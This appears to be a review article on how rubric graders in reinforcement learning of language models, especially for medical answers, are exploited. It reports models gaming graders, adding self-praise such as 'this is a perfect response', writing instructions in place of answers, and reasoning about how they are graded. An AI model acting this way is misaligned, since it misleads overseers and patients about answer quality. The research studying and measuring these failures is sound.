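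To test whether the small model gamed the grader because it could not earn the points by meeting the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates, the share of new credit that was undeserved, also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

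### The same models on HealthBench

As a check, the team scored both medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps. HealthBench uses different criteria, written by physicians, and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The scores below are out of 100.

| Training step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
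| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The weak-grader model peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, but by their scores it lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained, or about 19%. The strong-grader model improved until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. Its exploitation rate did not rise when its improvement slowed, so chance flips probably do not fully explain the rise in exploitation under the weak grader.

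The 1.5-point drop is small, but every later checkpoint scored below the peak, and the panel's score also fell in the second half of the run. A developer who relied on the training score would have trained to the end and released a slightly worse model than the step-200 model. The gap between the two runs is a larger loss. By step 450, the strong-grader model had gained 10.2 points on HealthBench, while the weak-grader model had gained 6.3.

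HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, so it can reveal credit that only the training grader would give, but it can't reveal a flaw that most rubrics share. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model even to the model trained with the strong grader.

### Three ways to credit an unmet criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 compared the graders' explanations and described the cause of the error in one sentence, leaving out the medical or scientific content. The team grouped these descriptions into three types, and a smaller model assigned every case to a type.

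One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. (The answers below are invented.)

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some of them. For example, an answer might state that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass but not mention the resulting dilution. In nearly all of these cases, the answer missed one part of an "A and B" criterion. In the few others, it gave fewer items than required, such as two symptoms instead of three. The grader made these mistakes despite being explicitly instructed to require every part.

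In 34.6% of cases, the grader treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. Suppose an answer tells a pregnant woman that slightly low haemoglobin is normal and doesn't always mean she lacks iron, but never mentions the reason, which is that extra plasma dilutes her blood. The grader fills in that reason, as someone who knows the physiology could, but the patient may not be able to. In about half of the cases of this type, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

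The remaining 29.4% were loose matches. In most of these, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required claim, as in "Your blood changes a great deal during pregnancy." In the others, the grader credited a related but different idea, such as the heart pumping more blood.

Whether such an error matters depends on the criterion. Leaving out the dilution probably harms nobody. But suppose a criterion requires an answer to send the feverish baby to hospital and to warn against waiting for the temperature to fall. A grader that gives credit for the first half alone rewards an answer that may leave the family waiting several hours before they go.

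GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both graders. These proportions also hardly changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues see this as a limitation of rubric grading in general rather than of one model. The form of the criteria probably determines the form of the errors. Any grader can overlook one half of a two-part criterion, and a better grader does so less often. Both graders also used the same rubrics and scored answers from the same starting model, whose near misses were probably similar in every run.

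Some of the similarity may come from the method, because the analysis includes only cases in which the grader accepted less than the panel required, and about seven-eighths of the cases that shaped the categories came from the weak grader. Still, if the policy had learned a single trick, the mix should have shifted towards that trick during training. The policy seems instead to have learned to write answers that come close to meeting many criteria.

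### Damaging answers on purpose

Researchers can also test graders without training anything, by damaging an answer and checking whether its score drops. In *RubricRobustness*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this for HealthBench and WildBench, a general benchmark. They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones.

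*RubricRobustness* found that reversing an answer's meaning clearly lowered its score, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Padding had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by even a quarter. The graders thus reliably caught reversed meanings but often failed to penalise filler. Deleting sentences is a useful comparison because it should lower the score wherever a criterion asks for the missing content, whereas padding leaves that content in place.

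Even the good result on reversed meanings has limits. If the slope is the change in a 0-to-1 score as the share of reversed sentences goes from 0 to 1, reversing half the sentences in an answer lowers its HealthBench score by only about 0.19, though few patients would be safe with such an answer. The score may not fall at all when only one sentence is wrong.

*When Rubrics Fail*, an Oxford study, took answers by OpenAI's o3 model and used another model to insert one clinical mistake into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs of original and altered answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, the most common result was an identical score for both answers. The rubric scores separated the two with an AUROC of 0.599, where 1 means the original always scores higher and 0.5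 is chance.

When the team regraded 2,039 of the pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were again the most common result. This suggests that the checklists have gaps, which a better grader can't fill, though a better grader reduces the over-acceptance that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

A very weak grader can miss even a direct contradiction between an answer and a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model write two answers to the same HealthBench conversation, one meant to meet a given criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting as the grader, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers instead reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% or 32.2% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer.

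Despite a manual check, some of the paired answers may not have done what the team intended. An unchanged verdict can also mean either that the grader accepted both answers or that it rejected both. The result therefore provides little evidence about over-acceptance in particular or about larger graders, but it does suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor choice for this job.

### How much a better grader helps

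Training with a more accurate grader doesn't always improve a policy's score much. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two policies of under 2 billion parameters with different graders and scored them with a separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter training grader with the much more capable GPT-OSS-20B raised one policy's HealthBench score from 14.0 to 15.8 and left the other's practically unchanged, at 26.0 and 26.1.

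GPT-OSS-20B graded less accurately in all four medical and science settings when it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, yet the policies trained on those ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that with finer ratings, fewer answers in a group receive the same reward, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. Most of the improvements were small, around a point or less on HealthBench.

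These results conflict with the Scale AI experiment less than they appear to. Mahmoud's two medical models had the same HealthBench score at step 50 and diverged only later, so a short or slow training run could easily miss the benefit of a better grader. The benefit also seems to level off as graders get stronger. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) compared graders with experts on 940 criteria and found that stronger graders agreed with the experts more and generally trained better models, but the gains became marginal beyond Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model.

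Mahmoud and colleagues trained with only two graders, too few to show how accurate a training grader has to be. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those at 92% or more improved it. But GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on only 75.8% of science criteria, and the science model trained with it still finished above its starting point by the panel's score, so a threshold from one task evidently can't be applied to another. Cost is now less of a reason to use a weak grader, since GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of GPT-OSS-120B in agreement with the panel, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model with it.

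All of Mahmoud's policies were Qwen2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Because training required so much computing power, the team ran each configuration only once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so another run might peak at a different step. But the difference between the graders was large in both subjects, and in medicine the exploitation rate under the weak grader rose by about as much at all three model sizes, which is harder to attribute to chance.

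The panel is the weakest part of the design because it also consists of language models. On a separate set of criteria marked by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the 15–21% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-grader run may therefore have been deserved. If the panel is lenient in the same way as the training grader, however, undeserved credit counts as genuine improvement and is missing from the exploitation rate.

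## Wording, tone and self-praise that sway a grader

In the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, graders misread an answer's content. Graders can also respond to features that have little to do with content, such as a stock phrase, a warm closing line or a sentence praising the answer. Suppose the reply to the parent of the feverish baby ends with "This answer covers all the urgent warning signs." The parent learns nothing from that sentence, but a grader checking whether the reply names three warning signs might count it as evidence that it does.

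In ordinary training it is hard to tell how much such a feature contributes to the score, because a grader has many biases at once, nobody observes the true quality of the answers, and nobody knows at which step the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these problems by introducing the bias themselves.

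### A planted bias

Their test environment, called CHERRL, uses two graders, both of them the open model Qwen3.5-27B. One marks the answer against its rubric in the usual way and gives what the team calls the clean score. The other looks only for one chosen feature. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second grader finds the feature and 0 if not. At every step of training, the team can therefore see how much of the reward comes from the rubric and how much from the feature.

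The bonus for self-praise is large. The infant-fever reply that included a drug dose scored 0.43. Removing the dose would raise its reward to 0.78, but keeping the dose and adding a line of self-praise would raise it to 0.93.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run rewarded one of four features:

- **Wording:** particular words or phrases. On HealthBench this was a closing line of the "feel free to ask" kind, and on VerInstruct it was words related to "empower".
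- **Tone:** a polite or reassuring ending, such as a blessing.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed layout, such as exactly three headed sections.

Six of the eight settings ended in gaming, where the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The table shows when gaming began and two figures explained below. The last column gives HealthBench scores for the models trained on HealthBench and, for the others, scores on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark.

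| Training set | Rewarded feature | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | did not begin | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
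| VerInstruct | Tone | did not begin | – | – |

### What the bonus cost

The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without any bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with the wording bonus raised it to 44.4, a gain about a third as large, and training with the tone bonus raised it only to 43.2. The self-praise model fell to 36.1. On IFBench, all three models trained with a bonus scored below the untrained model's 31.7, while training without a bonus gave 33.3. The paper reports one score per model, so a difference of a point or so between two features may be noise, but the drop for self-praise is much too large to be noise.

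It makes some sense that a closing phrase does less damage than self-praise. Once every answer in a group ends with "feel free to ask", they all receive the bonus, so only the clean score separates them. The phrase also takes up little room. Self-praise could do more harm if claims about the answer's quality replace the content, as happened in a science experiment described below. This is only a guess about the HealthBench run, because Wang, Hao and colleagues don't break down what the self-praising answers left out.

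A general chat benchmark alone would not have shown some of the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a grader compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus, but its IFBench score was almost ten points lower. The team suspects that the Arena-Hard grader rewards some of the same features, in which case it can't serve as an independent check.

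The clean score also comes from a language model, and "clean" means only that the team added no bonus to it. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about twice the 4.6-point (0.046) gain from training without a bonus. Averaging over many answers would partly cancel errors in both directions, but it wouldn't remove a bias that the grader had from the start.

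Tone is also less clear-cut than the other cases. Communication quality is one of HealthBench's five axes, and a kind reply may well serve a frightened parent better than a curt one. The flaw in the experiment is that a blessing earns the bonus regardless of the quality of the advice above it.

### When a shortcut takes hold

The team considered gaming to have started when two conditions held together. The first is that the average reward exceeds the average clean score by a minimum gap. Because the bonus is worth 0.5, this gap is half the share of answers that receive it, so a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five has the feature. The second is that the feature appears in a minimum share of the answers with a total reward of at least 0.99. The team smoothed both measures over five steps and combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15, 20, 25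 and 30%). The onset is the step that resulted most often from the twelve combinations.

The choice of thresholds hardly matters for most of the HealthBench runs. The twelve dates for the wording bonus all fall between steps 91 and 95. The dates for the format bonus on VerInstruct range from step 301 to step 443, so "step 301" is only approximate. The second requirement probably adds little on HealthBench, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as a top answer, while one without it needs a nearly perfect 0.99. The definition also doesn't require the clean score to fall, so the date marks when the shortcut spread, and any harm may come later.

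Why did self-praise take almost 400 steps longer than a closing phrase? Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at whether each feature already went together with good answers early in training. They took the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. If $p$ is the share of good answers that have the feature and $q$ the share of poor answers that have it, the odds ratio is

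$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, giving an odds ratio of 0.58. A ratio of 1 means no association. Within each dataset, gaming began later when the ratio was lower. The proposed explanation is that training for good answers also reinforces features that tend to occur in them. When a feature occurs mostly in poor answers, the rubric pushes its frequency down while the bonus pushes it up.

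With three runs per dataset, chance would produce this exact ordering in both about once in 36 tries. The ratios are also imprecise. When the team repeated the HealthBench wording run with smaller and larger bonuses, the ratio varied between 0.79 and 0.91, a range as large as the difference between some of the features. The two self-praise runs differ clearly from the rest, but the evidence for the finer ordering is weak. Since the highest ratios are barely above 1, the data mainly support the narrower claim that a feature that conflicts with good answers takes longer to exploit.

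Rarity could also be part of the explanation, since GRPO learns only from differences between answers in a group. With 16 answers per group, a phrase the model uses in one answer in ten will appear in 81% of groups, while a phrase it uses in one in a thousand will appear in fewer than 2%. The team attributes the lack of gaming in two settings to rarity, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. If Qwen3-4B seldom praised its own answers at the start, that alone might explain much of the delay.

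How quickly a shortcut spreads after the onset appears to depend on how hard it is to produce. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the wording in all 300 attempts, the tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the fixed format in only 66%. The format was also the only one that spread slowly. Its share of the top answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, while the HealthBench closing phrase went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Changing the bonus had little effect on how fast the format spread. The conclusion rests on a single difficult feature but is plausible. It suggests that larger models, which can easily produce a three-part layout, would have fewer shortcuts that spread slowly.

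Gaming began earlier when the bonus was larger. On HealthBench, gaming of the closing phrase began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Even the smallest bonus is worth 30% of a perfect rubric score, so we can't infer from this experiment how long gaming would take to begin if a real grader had only a slight preference, of perhaps two or three points. The known onset steps can also be used to check methods that look for gaming in training logs, including the team's own detection agent.

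### Self-praise that nobody planted

Self-praise also turns up in rubric training without a planted bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) as one of the earlier reports of self-praise and flattery. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 4 Maverick model at Meta to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, its answers began to include lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

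One of their prompts asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model wrote the jokes and put a note after most of them explaining which requirements the joke met. It then revised one joke and reprinted the whole set more than once. Another prompt asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The model finished the invitation, started counting the exclamation marks in its answer, and produced one rewritten version after another. These answers came from runs without the team's safeguards, which were extra criteria against such artefacts and a grader trained on experts' verdicts.

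The reward in this work was 1 if the grader accepted every criterion and 0 otherwise. This may have made self-praise especially effective, because a claim like "all instructions are followed" bears on every criterion at once, while a sentence about exclamation marks can help with only one. He and colleagues describe the artefacts without counting them, so their report establishes that the problem occurs but not how often.

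*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement, using science questions. In one set-up, a large teacher model saw each rubric and wrote answers to score well on it. A smaller student model learned to imitate those answers, then underwent reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the student's answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

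One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The student's answer stated that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It received full marks. A student trained by another method wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

The team then told the same grader to re-mark the flagged answers, giving no credit for such claims alone and quoting the text that met each criterion. The average over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since the unflagged answers kept their old scores, the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 on average. This is close to the 0.5 bonus in CHERRL, so that bonus seems less exaggerated than it first appears, at least for a policy trained against its grader for hundreds of steps.

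The figure of 0.404 may not be exact, because a grader told to be suspicious may also take away credit that an answer deserved. The comparison with the other training method doesn't settle this. Its answers fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of them, so hardly any went through the stricter marking. In the paper's final comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with a similar warning and gave the two science students trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning 0.682 and 0.815. Those scores may come from other checkpoints, but they still show that the size of the correction could depend a good deal on which model does the regrading.

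Wang, Shi and colleagues think the habit started with the teacher. The team had instructed it to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and its answers may have contained claims of completeness alongside real content. The student copied both, and reinforcement learning then favoured the claims because they were enough to score points. When the team removed the instruction to maximise the score, the student began to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it advised giving a quantitative example and ending with a clear conclusion, did neither, and received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for this pattern flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

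The medical version of this would be a reply to the parent that reads "Explain the fever threshold and list the warning signs." A doctor would see at once that this is useless. Wang, Shi and colleagues also trained on HealthBench, but they analyzed false claims only on the science questions, so the rate of such answers in medical training is unknown. Giving every answer full marks also hinders training. At step 600 of the first science run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the policy could learn nothing further from the rubric score on those questions.

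### Fixed replies and a grader's own style

An extreme case from outside medicine shows that an answer may need very little content to score well. Zheng and colleagues' *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested "null models", which give the same fixed reply to every question. Such a model could beat real chatbots on popular benchmarks where a language model picks the better of two answers, if its reply was crafted to exploit the grader's instructions. This was a deliberate attack, and the graders had no checklist for each question. A criterion such as "states the correct fever threshold" gives a grader something definite to look for, which ought to make a fixed reply much less successful, but the answer about solid-state drives suggests that this protection is far from complete.

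Graders can also favour text that resembles their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), again outside medicine and without rubrics. Neither CHERRL nor *OPD Before RL* isolates the effect, although both used a Qwen grader to train Qwen models. During training, a grader's fixed preference for its own model family would largely cancel, because all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy. The preference matters more when a benchmark compares models from different companies. If GPT-4.1 scores OpenAI's style even slightly higher, a HealthBench ranking that uses it as the grader favours OpenAI's models, and checking the ranking with a second OpenAI model wouldn't help. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model's gains on rubrics it grades itself may not carry over to stronger graders.

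### Models that reason about how they are graded

None of these shortcuts requires a model to detect that a grader exists. In CHERRL, for example, a phrase appeared by chance, earned a bonus and became more common. But larger models do sometimes reason explicitly about grading. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a research post published by OpenAI, defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. During the part of o3's training that the post studied, before any safety training, this OpenAI reasoning model metagamed more frequently on difficult engineering tasks and on tests of honesty and rule-following. In one test about falsified logs, the model wrote that a language model might be doing the scoring and that the environment "may evaluate based on presence of certain keywords".

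This evidence is not medical, and reasoning about a grader is not the same as gaming it. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the stretch of training studied. Metagaming, or reasoning about a grader or oversight, appeared in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of ordinary traffic. A low rate in the written reasoning can be hard to interpret, though. On the falsified-logs test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples before the later stages of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct also fell. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

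The system card for a later model, GPT-5.6, discusses metagaming in evaluations and training. Forkast, a news site, says the card reports more of it than in GPT-5.5. Neither these results nor those for o3 concern rubric-graded medical answers. In CHERRL, Qwen3-4B needed 460 steps before self-praise became established on HealthBench, possibly because it rarely produced any by chance. Metagaming in medical training could remove that obstacle, since a model that infers that another language model will grade its answer could deliberately add a reassuring claim of completeness.

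## Longer answers and length-adjusted scores

A longer answer can get a higher rubric score even when the grader makes no mistakes and ignores style, because an answer that includes more information usually meets more of the positive criteria.

Suppose there are 20 sensible things to tell the parent of the feverish baby, and the rubric gives equal points for five of them. A model that picks four of the 20 at random will include one of the five on average and score 0.2. A model that picks 12 at random will include three on average and score 0.6, without any better medical knowledge. A doctor replying in four sentences would try to choose the four things that matter most, and much of the skill lies in that choice, which the longer answer largely avoids.

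Some extra text is still useful. A sentence explaining that 38 °C already counts as a fever in a three-week-old may persuade the parent to take the baby in. The DR. INFO answer about the bleeding haemophilia patient would have been better with one more line giving the dose of clotting factor. A clinician who asks for a summary of treatment options probably wants more detail than a frightened parent does. But that detail does harm if the parent has to read through it to find the instruction to go to hospital.

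OpenAI acknowledges both sides of this in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and repeated the statement in May in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant. The company warns that developers can use long answers to raise scores artificially, "without underlying improvements in usability and safety in real-world use".

### OpenAI's adjustment

OpenAI's response was to correct the scores for the length of the final answer. If $R$ is the unadjusted score on a scale of 0 to 100 and $L$ is the average length in characters, the adjusted score is

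$$R_{\text{adj}}=R-k\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, subtracts $k$ points for every 500 characters above that length, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The value of $k$ is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard, 1.47 for Professional and 0.20 for Consensus. OpenAI estimated these values by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the scores.

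The table applies the formula to OpenAI's published HealthBench results for its Instant models, the fast versions that most ChatGPT users had by default.

| Model | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | −1.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | −0.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | +1.7 | 49.6 |
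| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | +0.5 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.1 Instant beats GPT-5.3 Instant by 2.9 points before the length adjustment, but its answers are 484 characters longer, and the two models tie after the adjustment. From GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant, the score rises by 3.0 points unadjusted and 1.8 adjusted, so the adjustment removes 1.2 points, or 40% of the gain, for 198 extra characters. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 Instant, a loss of 0.6 points becomes a gain of 0.8 after the adjustment. The table has no margins of error, so differences this small may be noise.

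The effect is much larger for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write longer answers. GPT-5 scored 63.1 on HealthBench with answers averaging 2,904 characters, and GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222. Adjusting for length lowers GPT-5's score to 57.7 and GPT-5.1's to 50.9, which turns a 1.1-point improvement into a 6.8-point decline.

### What an adjusted gain can and cannot show

The tie between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant means their scores differ by about what OpenAI's models typically gain from writing 484 more characters. It doesn't show that those characters were padding, because the slope comes from scores alone, and a grader gives the same points for meeting a criterion whether or not the sentence that meets it helps the patient. If GPT-5.1 Instant used the extra space to explain the fever threshold, the adjustment removed credit for that too.

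The length adjustment also does not show that GPT-5.5 Instant's remaining 1.8-point gain reflects better medical answers. The model could have gained those points by using phrases the grader tends to reward, or by briefly mentioning things that earn credit. In one experiment, shortening a rubric-trained model's answers did not restore their quality, so length is not the only reason a score can fail to reflect quality.

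A more direct test would be to raise the verbosity of GPT-5.3 Instant until its answers also averaged 1,922 characters. The formula predicts that it would then score 49.1. If the older model scored 50.9 instead, length alone could explain the whole unadjusted gain. Physicians would still have to read both sets of answers to find out whether the longer ones were better for patients.

### Is a straight line good enough?

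A straight line assumes that the fifth block of 500 characters adds as many points as the first. This is unlikely for very long answers, since a model tends to put the most obvious advice first and a rubric with ten criteria has a limited number of points. Whether GPT-5.1 ranks above GPT-5 depends on this assumption. The formula deducts 13.3 points from GPT-5.1's score. If extra length stopped adding points at 3,000 characters, the right deduction would be 6.0, and GPT-5.1 would have an adjusted score of 58.2, just above GPT-5's 57.7. GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer than GPT-5's but scored only 1.1 points more. This could be because it was a weaker model or because length had already stopped helping, and the averages can't distinguish between the two.

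The slope also comes only from OpenAI's models. Suppose another developer's model gains only 1 point for every 500 extra characters, because it covers the essentials early and then adds background. At 4,000 characters, it would have gained 4 points from the extra length, but the adjustment would subtract 12. A model that meets more criteria in each paragraph than OpenAI's models do could instead lose too few points. Fitting a separate slope for each model would solve this, but it requires running each one at several lengths.

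Measuring length in characters causes a smaller problem, because HealthBench has conversations in 49 languages, and 2,000 characters of Chinese hold far more information than 2,000 characters of English. The difference mostly cancels out when two models answer the same full set of questions in the same languages, but it would distort a comparison of one model's scores across languages.

### Breaking even on 500 characters

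Because the penalty is fixed, a developer can calculate when extra text will raise the length-adjusted score. On HealthBench, 500 more characters must raise the average score by at least 2.99 points to offset the penalty. The infant-fever rubric has 23 positive points, so a 5-point criterion is worth 21.7 points on the 100-point scale. If such rubrics were typical, a developer could add a standard 500-character paragraph to every answer and offset the penalty as long as the paragraph met one such criterion in about one conversation in seven, even if it met no criterion in the other six.

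A length adjustment discourages long padding but gives almost no protection against a single sentence that the grader or the checklist overvalues. Adding "How is the baby feeding?" loses about 0.15 points for length and gains 21.7. The penalty would be only slightly larger for the closing phrases and lines of self-praise that CHERRL rewarded.

The bonus for brevity has the opposite weakness, because it can reward an answer for leaving out useful advice. Cutting the advice against cold baths from the infant-fever answer would lower its score, since the answer would lose 13 points and be only one sentence shorter. But cutting useful advice that no criterion mentions loses no points and earns a small bonus. There may be a good deal of such advice if Dixit and Hosseini's models were right about the gaps in HealthBench Professional. If no criterion mentions an answer's most important caveat, the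 answer can have a higher adjusted score without it.

The formula as stated would give a blank answer a bonus of 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on Hard, though a blank answer could also incur penalties because some negative criteria describe omissions. On Hard, where GPT-5.5 Instant averages only 21.3 points unadjusted, many individual answers probably earn fewer points than they lose for their length. No developer would release a model that leaves difficult questions unanswered, but the example shows that the adjusted score is safe to report and less safe to use as a training reward.

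The bonus already affects published comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduces new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Sol scores 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench before the length adjustment and 3.6 points higher after it, so two-thirds of the reported gain comes from answers that are 408 characters shorter. OpenAI states that Luna improved on every evaluation, but on the full HealthBench only its adjusted score rose, from 51.4 to 53.3, while its unadjusted score fell from 50.9 to 50.7.

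Luna's 1.9-point gain may be a real improvement, since it earned nearly the same rubric points in 18% fewer characters and most people prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. But the gain doesn't mean that Luna's advice is more accurate or safer.

### Why Consensus barely moves

The penalty on Consensus is one-fifteenth of the penalty on the full set. In a chart published with its gpt-oss models, OpenAI labels the Consensus criteria as validated by at least two physicians. Seven OpenAI models in the chart range from 32.0 to 59.8 on full HealthBench, but only from 82.6 to 92.8 on Consensus. Newer models score about 95 on Consensus, so a longer answer can add very little to their scores.

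Dividing the penalty by the points a model still lacks makes the versions look more alike. GPT-5.5 Instant is 49.1 points short of full marks on HealthBench and 5.4 short on Consensus. By OpenAI's slopes, 500 more characters would recover about 6% of the missing points on HealthBench and 4% on Consensus. So most of the difference in slopes is probably due to Consensus scores being closer to the maximum. The rest may come from the content of the criteria. Two physicians are more likely to agree that an answer must mention the emergency department than that it must mention feeding, and even a short answer can mention the emergency department.

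Consensus scores are therefore hard to inflate by writing more, but they don't separate current models well. After length adjustment, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant differ by 0.1 points on Consensus and 5.5 points on Professional.

### The earlier method: length-controlled AlpacaEval

General chatbot benchmarks met this problem first. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate. There is no rubric, but the grader favours longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, and estimated it with a logistic regression:

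$$P(\text{win})=\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\text{sd}(\Delta L)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term is the difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers and $\phi_m$ is how much length matters for this model. The last term allows for instructions $x$ that are hard or easy for the baseline. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

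This differs from OpenAI's adjustment in two useful ways. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length changes the adjustment only slightly more than a large one does. The team also fitted $\phi_m$ separately for each model, so no model's adjustment depends on a slope estimated from a competitor's answers.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose corrected win rate still rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out something the user needs.

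The corrected rankings also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be chance. An older GPT-4 version with short answers climbed 20 places, while several open models that developers had tuned on preference data fell eight. The team considers this consistent with open models having exploited the grader's bias toward longer answers. Arena voters may also be swayed by surface features, as the paper acknowledges, but their votes at least provide a check that involves people. OpenAI's system cards report no comparable test of whether length-adjusted HealthBench scores agree better with physicians or patients.

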